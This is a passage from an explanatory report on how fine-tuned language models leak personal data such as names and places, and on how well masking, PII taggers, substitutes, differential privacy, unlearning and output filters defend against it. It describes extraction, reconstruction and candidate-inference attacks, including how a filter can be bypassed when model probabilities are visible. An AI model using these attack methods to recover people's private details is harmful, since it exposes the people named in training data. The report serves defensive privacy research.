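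Furukawa and Oprea's data cannot fully test this. They chose US cities with at least 20,000 inhabitants, which excludes hamlets. They also matched each invented person's city to any place of residence mentioned in the original post, so some records may contain a clue.

A better experiment would choose places and names that are equally probable under the base model in the same sentence, then assign them at random to invented people. Each record would have two versions, only one of which included a geographical clue. The experiment would also vary how many people share a town independently of how often each record repeats.

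To measure memory without the prior, they could fine-tune two models on data that differ in one detail. Pashcroft's record would say "Harrowmere" in the first dataset and "Quarrick Sands", another invented place, in the second. The measure would be

memory = ½ × [ log(P₁(Harrowmere) / P₁(Quarrick Sands)) − log(P₂(Harrowmere) / P₂(Quarrick Sands)) ]

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities from the two models. General knowledge, clues in the text and other people's records affect both models in nearly the same way, so their effects largely cancel. If each model made its own version of the answer 20 times as likely, the result would be log 20, whatever the priors were.

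The researchers would then repeat the test with two names instead of two towns. If towns and names gave the same result, the model would have memorized both equally well, and locations would be easier to recover in ordinary attacks because of their priors and clues. If towns scored higher only when many people shared them, the cause would probably be their recurrence across records. If towns scored higher even when each belonged to one person, that would mean fine-tuning stores places more strongly than names.

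## How well masking and other defences protect each type

Masking can stop a model from memorising a town's name, but an attacker can still guess the town if the rest of the sentence reveals it. Experiments on defences mostly measure how well they prevent memorisation, and mostly for people's names.

### Masking before fine-tuning

Lukas and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on the ECHR judgments. One had no defence, one was trained with differential privacy at ε = 8, one was trained on masked text, and one used both defences. The attacks in the table target people's names.

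| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction, precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Candidate inference, 100 names | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership test on whole records, AUC | 96% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Perplexity on unseen judgments | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Masking stopped all three attacks on names, but it made the model clearly worse at predicting court text, raising its perplexity from 9 to 16. Much of this increase may be unavoidable, because the undefended model's perplexity also rose, to 14, when the researchers masked the personal details it generates. This suggests that most of the increase comes from the missing details themselves, and a smaller part from worse prediction of the rest of the text.

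The masked model also memorised the rest of each record. An attacker who already has a record can often tell that it was in the training data (AUC 82%), even though the names in it were masked for training.

The zeros in the table are partly a product of the test. Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to mask names and to count leaks, so a name that the taggers miss both times is not counted. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that masking cannot fully prevent leakage. They cite results from the TAB court cases, where a tagger trained on human annotations found 84% to 93% of the personal information and one without that training found 77%. A stricter test would plant invented people in the files before masking and then search the model's output for those exact names, without a tagger.

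### What taggers miss

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) measured how much personal information common tools find. The study filled templates with invented details to make 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mixture of languages. The table shows recall for Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool, and for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, given instructions but no special training.

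| Type | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen2.5, tidy text | Qwen2.5, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Places | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| E-mail addresses | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card numbers | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Social security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |

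SpaCy's tagger and Presidio had identical recall for people and places, because Presidio uses spaCy to find them. Presidio finds numbers with a fixed format by matching patterns, which works well whatever the surrounding text. Qwen2.5 often labelled credit card numbers as social security numbers, which the researchers count as a miss, although a masking tool that made the same mistake would still hide the number.

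In messy text, every tool was worst at finding places. Zafar and Nowaczyk attribute spaCy's poor results to unfamiliar town names, since their software had invented names such as "Kellieborough". The tools would probably find London or Leeds more often. But an unusual place, such as a little-known village, is hard to guess and narrows the search to few people, so the places a tool misses may be the ones that most need masking.

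To see how many mentions stay unmasked at these rates, suppose the law firm's files mention people 10,000 times and places 4,000 times, and the firm uses Presidio to mask both.

| Type | Mentions | Left in tidy text | Left in messy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 330 | 490 |
| Places | 4,000 | 1,100 | 2,172 |

More than half of the places in messy files would stay in the training text. The real number could be higher, because Zafar and Nowaczyk count any overlap between the tool's answer and the true entity as a success, even if the tool finds only "Ottoline" in "Ottoline Pashcroft".

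The effect on leakage depends on how the misses are spread. In the GPT-2 experiments, a name that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. If the firm's files mention Pashcroft 20 times and the tool misses one mention, her name should leak about a twentieth as often as before. A town with 20 mentions would keep about 11 and leak roughly half as often, if the same relationship holds for places. But a tool that doesn't recognise "Harrowmere" may miss all 20 mentions, leaving the town unprotected.

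Masking can protect organisations even less well, since some tools aren't designed to detect them. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a masking system that found 206 organisations and six facilities in 1,124 user queries, and notes that neither type is within Presidio's scope. In *PIIBench* (2026), a collection of texts from many sources, Presidio correctly identified none of the 207 mentions of organisations. SpaCy is designed to detect organisations, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.07. Lukas and colleagues avoided this gap by combining Presidio with Flair, a tagger that recognises organisations and products as well as people and places.

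*PIIBench* reports much worse results for people too, with an F1 of 0.26 for both tools, partly because it requires the exact start and end of each name and partly because F1 also penalises false alarms. A recall of 97% on tidy templates therefore doesn't guarantee similar recall on a particular hospital's notes. Recall on real clinical text can also vary between types of information. Lukas and colleagues cite a tagger that found 97% of names but 80% of care unit numbers.

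Masking tools find a personal detail more easily when the text names its type. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (Singh and Narayanan, 2025) tested three tools on about 17,000 generated texts, each built around one personal detail. Among the simplest texts, Presidio found nothing in 3% of those that named the type of detail, as in "postcode" before a postcode, and in 12% of those that didn't. Among texts built around a person's name, Presidio found nothing in 7%, Piiranha in 10% and Starpii, a tool made for computer code, in 23%. These figures understate how often the tools missed names, because they exclude texts where a tool missed the name but found another detail.

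Newer tools narrow some of the gaps. On details that *REDACT* (2026) classes as highly sensitive, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 77%, compared with 7% for Presidio. The best tool still depends on the type. In legal and medical texts, the general-purpose tools in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) did best on e-mail addresses, phone numbers and street addresses, while a model trained for the task did better on names. An organisation that chooses a tool by its average score could pick one that is weak on the type it cares about most.

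### What to put in place of an entity

Once the software finds an entity, the developer must choose what to replace it with. The options differ in how much information they leave for an attacker and how much they damage the text.

| Replacement | The example sentence | What an attacker can still use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholder | █████ of █████ told the court | The surrounding words | The text loses even the type of entity |
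| Placeholder with type | PERSON of CITY told the court | The type, which shortens the list of candidates | The model learns to write placeholders |
| Consistent code | PERSON-17 of CITY-4 told the court | Every other sentence with the same code | One successful guess exposes all those sentences |
| Invented substitute | Edmund Vask of Leeds told the court | Real names that the tagger missed, if they stand out | The text contains false facts |
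| Broader term | A claimant from the north told the court | The region | The text loses detail |

Lukas and colleagues chose neutral placeholders because these give an attacker the least information. They warn that using the same code for a person throughout makes that person easier to identify, because an attacker can combine details from many sentences. For example, PERSON-17 might be described as a nurse in one file, a mother of twins in another and a claimant in a third.

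Training on masked text also teaches a model to write placeholders. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that a model under attack produced 1,788 placeholders before it was fine-tuned to write follow-up plans with masked personal details, and 4,507 afterwards. Some of them probably replaced names, which helps privacy but would be a nuisance in a tool for writing letters.

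Unlike placeholders, invented substitutes can hide the tagger's mistakes. If the tagger finds 95% of names and replaces them with realistic ones, only about one name in 20 in the training text is real, and an attacker who extracts a name can't easily tell whether it is real. With placeholders, any unusual name that the model produces is more likely to be real. Substitutes protect less well if every mention gets a new one, because a name that the tagger always misses would then be the only one that keeps recurring. Using the same substitute each time a name appears avoids this, but brings back the links between sentences that mention that name.

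Substitutes hide places much less well, because a tool that misses more than half of the place names leaves more real ones than invented ones in the text. Substitutes can also clash with the rest of the text, for example if the tool changes the claimant's home town to Leeds but leaves in the ferry they take across the Mersey to work. A reader may notice the clash, and a model trained on many such sentences learns incorrect geography. A substitute name may also belong to a real person, whom the model might then describe as a party to a dismissal case.

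*SurrogateShield* replaces details in a user's query with substitutes before sending the query to a language model, then restores the originals in the reply. In its tests, no substitute remained in the replies. Restoring the originals requires a table that matches them to their substitutes, which would be a target for thieves. A developer preparing training text does not need to restore the originals and can delete the table.

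Replacing details with broader terms works well if enough people share those terms. A related statistical method, k-anonymity, replaces details such as a city with categories that each occur at least k times in the data. If the text says only "the north" and the region has 40 equally likely towns, an attacker's first guess is right 2.5% of the time. A neutral placeholder would lower this to 0.1% if the country had 1,000 equally likely towns, but with either replacement the model can't memorise the town itself. Broader terms suit places, dates and ages, but the only useful equivalent for a name is a role such as "the claimant".

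Another argument for general wording, from Batan Arachchige and colleagues, is that an attacker can see from a label such as "e-mail address" what the software removed and where, while a phrase such as "several addresses" reads like ordinary text. They applied such rewriting to a model's output rather than its training data. The rewritten text scored 82% and 72% on two datasets by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 98% on both for Presidio's placeholders. The meaning changed much less, with similarity scores of 96% to 98%. They did not run a reconstruction attack on the two kinds of text, so whether general wording is safer remains untested.

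### Differential privacy and names that recur

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record. In the version that these studies use, the training procedure first works out how each record would change the model, a list of numbers called a gradient. It then shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to the total:

update = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

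Here gᵢ is the gradient of record i, ‖gᵢ‖ its length, C the maximum length and B the number of records in the batch. Capping the length at C limits the effect of an unusual record that would otherwise change the model a lot, such as the only one about Ottoline Pashcroft.

The limit applies to records, and a name can occur in many of them. Each record that mentions Pashcroft may add its own permitted effect. If her name is in k records, then, leaving aside the small allowance δ, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to

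Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^(kε) × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O)

where D′ now leaves out all k records. At ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000 for one record and 26 billion for three, which rules out practically nothing. Lukas and colleagues describe the problem as a difference between the people who contributed a text and the people it is about. If a dozen colleagues discuss Pashcroft's illness by e-mail, differential privacy can hide that any one of them wrote about it, while the model still learns that she is ill. Treating all their messages as a single record would solve this, but a developer rarely knows in advance which messages belong together, and protecting large groups requires much more noise.

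The noise added by differential privacy protected GPT-2 better than the formal guarantee suggests. Reconstruction of names fell to 1% or less for every model size and dataset. Models trained with differential privacy never leaked a name that occurred only once, though undefended models sometimes did.

Extraction fell less evenly across the datasets. For GPT-2 Large, recall for names dropped from 23.0% to 3.0% on ECHR and from 7.2% to 2.3% on Enron, but only from 13.6% to 6.5% on Yelp. Most names in the Yelp reviews are first names, so some of the remaining matches may be common names that the model wrote by chance.

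Candidate inference remained the most successful attack. With 100 candidates, it picked the right name 8.3% of the time on ECHR, 3.8% on Enron and 4.3% on the reviews. With 500 candidates, the ECHR figure fell to 3.7%, still almost 19 times the 0.2% expected from random guessing. Some of this advantage may come from names that recur across records, and some from general patterns, such as which surnames are likely in a given country's courts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

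Extraction also fell for other types in the ECHR judgments, from 16.3% to 4.1% for organisations and from 14.1% to 2.8% for case numbers. For Enron, Lukas and colleagues found e-mail addresses but no real phone numbers in the output of the model trained with differential privacy, although the two are about equally long. An address can often be worked out from its owner's name, but a phone number has to be memorised digit by digit. Lukas and colleagues report no reconstruction results for places.

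Diera and colleagues cover places in their experiments on BERT. They added differential privacy to partial fine-tuning, so the right baseline is the partially fine-tuned model without it. The table shows the share of private entities in the Enron e-mails that each model produced.

| Type | Base model | Partial fine-tuning | Partial fine-tuning with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and cities | 28.1% | 28.0% | 5.0% |
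| Other locations | 20.5% | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| People | 4.1% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| Organisations | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Facilities | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Sums of money | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Other numbers | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0.5% |

With ε = 9.79, differential privacy cut the rates for cities and for people by about the same proportion, just over 80%, so it did not close the gap between the two types. Accuracy in sorting the e-mails also fell sharply, from 86% to 68%. On the blogs, where ε was 7.38, accuracy fell from 50% to 36%, and hardly any entities of any type remained in the output.

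Most of this reduction probably came from the noise damaging BERT's ability to write, rather than from protecting the private e-mails. A defence that erased every trace of the e-mails would return the rate for countries and cities to the base model's 28%, but the rate fell to 5%. Diera and colleagues report that the text became much less coherent and varied, and a model that writes poor text names fewer places, private or not. They used a basic form of the training method and expect newer ones to lose less accuracy. The same kind of training made AnonCAT, the hospital's de-identification model, miss more identifiers.

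Lukas and colleagues also suggest combining masking with differential privacy. They would mask only the entities that differential privacy protects poorly, such as names that occur in many records, and rely on its noise to protect the rare ones. This might preserve more of the text, but they did not test it. For places, it would mean masking the common towns, which an attacker can often guess anyway.

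### Unlearning and training a model to withhold

The Munich researchers compared differential privacy with three methods that target personal details directly. They tested all four on models whose training inputs contained names that the models were never required to output.

- **UnDial**, an unlearning method, continues training after fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate its own predictions, except that the method lowers the probability of the details it should forget.
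- **Regularisation** applies the same correction during fine-tuning, alternating with the normal training.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** shows the finished model pairs of texts, one with personal details and one with the details masked, and trains it to prefer the masked one.

The next table gives average counts for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on the hospital's discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans match the real ones. The right-name counts come from the stronger attack, which also supplies the name's first letter.

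| Training | Task score | Right name | Different names from anywhere in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.52 | 25 | 719 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 | 1,081 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 | 273 |
| UnDial | 0.70 | 29 | 1,161 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 31 | 1,007 |

Differential privacy gave the best result, reducing the number of correct names by about 40%. This is close to the most that could be expected, because the base model already produced 25 correct names. A defence that removed everything the model had learned from the summaries would cut the count from 46 to about 25, or by 45%. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as leaving much room for improvement. The number of different names varied so much between runs that only the reduction from differential privacy stands out.

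With regularisation, the model leaked names more often in the one run reported. Given the first letter, it produced the right name 6,841 times, compared with 91 in the matching run without a defence. The researchers attribute regularisation's poor results to a conflict between the two training objectives.

For the synthetic financial documents, the table shows how many details of each type one run of each method recovered, this time without the first letter.

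| Type | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Differential privacy (ε = 6) | UnDial | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,402 | 3,601 | 3,563 | 4,031 or 2,717 | 2,616 |
| Companies | 3,092 | 2,892 | 3,030 | 3,007 | 2,024 |
| E-mail addresses | 2,176 | 2,695 | 2,332 | 2,088 | 2,586 |
| Street addresses | 577 | 990 | 739 | 457 | 295 |
| Classification accuracy | 12% | 87% | 75% | 76% | 79% |

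The paper gives two conflicting counts of names for UnDial, so they don't show whether it protected names. Fine-tuning added about 400 street addresses and 500 e-mail addresses to what the base model produced. Differential privacy removed more than half of each increase. UnDial brought both types below the base model's level, while DPO did so only for street addresses and left most of the increase in e-mail addresses. A developer who measured only names would have missed most of these differences. All three methods lowered the classifier's accuracy by at least eight percentage points.

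The only separate figures for locations come from the pathology reports, and the counts are small. The base model produced 25 locations, the ordinary fine-tuned model 8, and the model fine-tuned with differential privacy 18. The researchers suggest that the noise added by differential privacy may have led the model to produce more memorised or made-up details. A simpler explanation is that differential privacy kept the model closer to the base model, which already produced more locations. Names follow the same pattern, with counts of 196, 81 and 172 in the same order. The model with differential privacy also learned its task badly, with an F1 score of 0.55 instead of 0.86.

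The ranking of defences changed with model size. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, DPO reduced the number of different names from 310 to 18, while differential privacy raised it to 558. The base model produced 1,002, so DPO must have taught the model to avoid writing names in general, not just undone the fine-tuning. That protects against an attacker who reads the output, but the names may still be in the model. When the researchers reworded their request to the smaller model, DPO reduced the number of different names by only about 3%, but nearly all of those names were baseline leakage, so this result is weak evidence about whether private names had survived.

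Places are usually harder to unlearn than names because a model needs place names for ordinary sentences. UnDial needs a list of details to forget, and the Munich researchers used between 1,500 and about 17,700 names, depending on the dataset. A hospital could make a model less likely to write "Ottoline Pashcroft" without much loss, but it can't suppress "Liverpool" in the same way. It would have to weaken the link between one patient and the city. Model editing, which changes selected parameters to remove a particular fact, has the same difficulty. An edit that removes a patient's home town has to leave the model's general knowledge of the town intact, and the developer has to know which links to remove.

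### Filtering what the model writes

A filter can also block personal details after the model has generated them. Batan Arachchige and colleagues built one, CTIGuardian, for the models they had fine-tuned on reports of cyberattacks. A second language model first checks whether a user is asking for sensitive details. If so, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise the fine-tuned model replies, and the second model rewrites any sensitive parts of the reply in general terms. The second model learns both tasks from a few handwritten examples, without further training.

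With GPT-4o mini as the second model, e-mail and IP addresses no longer leaked from either dataset. Leak rates for port numbers fell from at least 18% to below 2%, and those for internet domains fell to zero on one dataset and 1.4% on the other. Software versions were the hardest to catch, probably because a short version number looks like many harmless numbers. Their leak rates fell from 19.4% to 6.7% on one dataset and from 20.4% to 5.4% on the other. An open model, Mistral 7B, also removed all e-mail and IP addresses but left 9.7% and 10.8% of the software versions. Presidio leaked more than CTIGuardian in every category, even after the researchers added patterns for ports, versions and disguised addresses.

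The average reduction with GPT-4o mini was 92% on one dataset and 94% on the other, but the researchers did not test people or places. Names should be easier to recognise than version numbers. Places could be harder to filter, since removing every town would ruin many useful answers, and removing only private links would require distinguishing them from public ones.

The filter adds about 2.3 seconds to each reply and can make mistakes at both stages. In a sample of 1,000 requests from each dataset, GPT-4o mini let through 10% of the harmful requests from one dataset and 4% from the other. The filter also requires the organisation to send possibly private replies to another model, in this case one run by an outside company.

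A filter leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can skip the filter. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need a reply, because candidate inference only compares how likely the sentence is with each candidate name. A filter helps against that attack only if the service also hides the probabilities.
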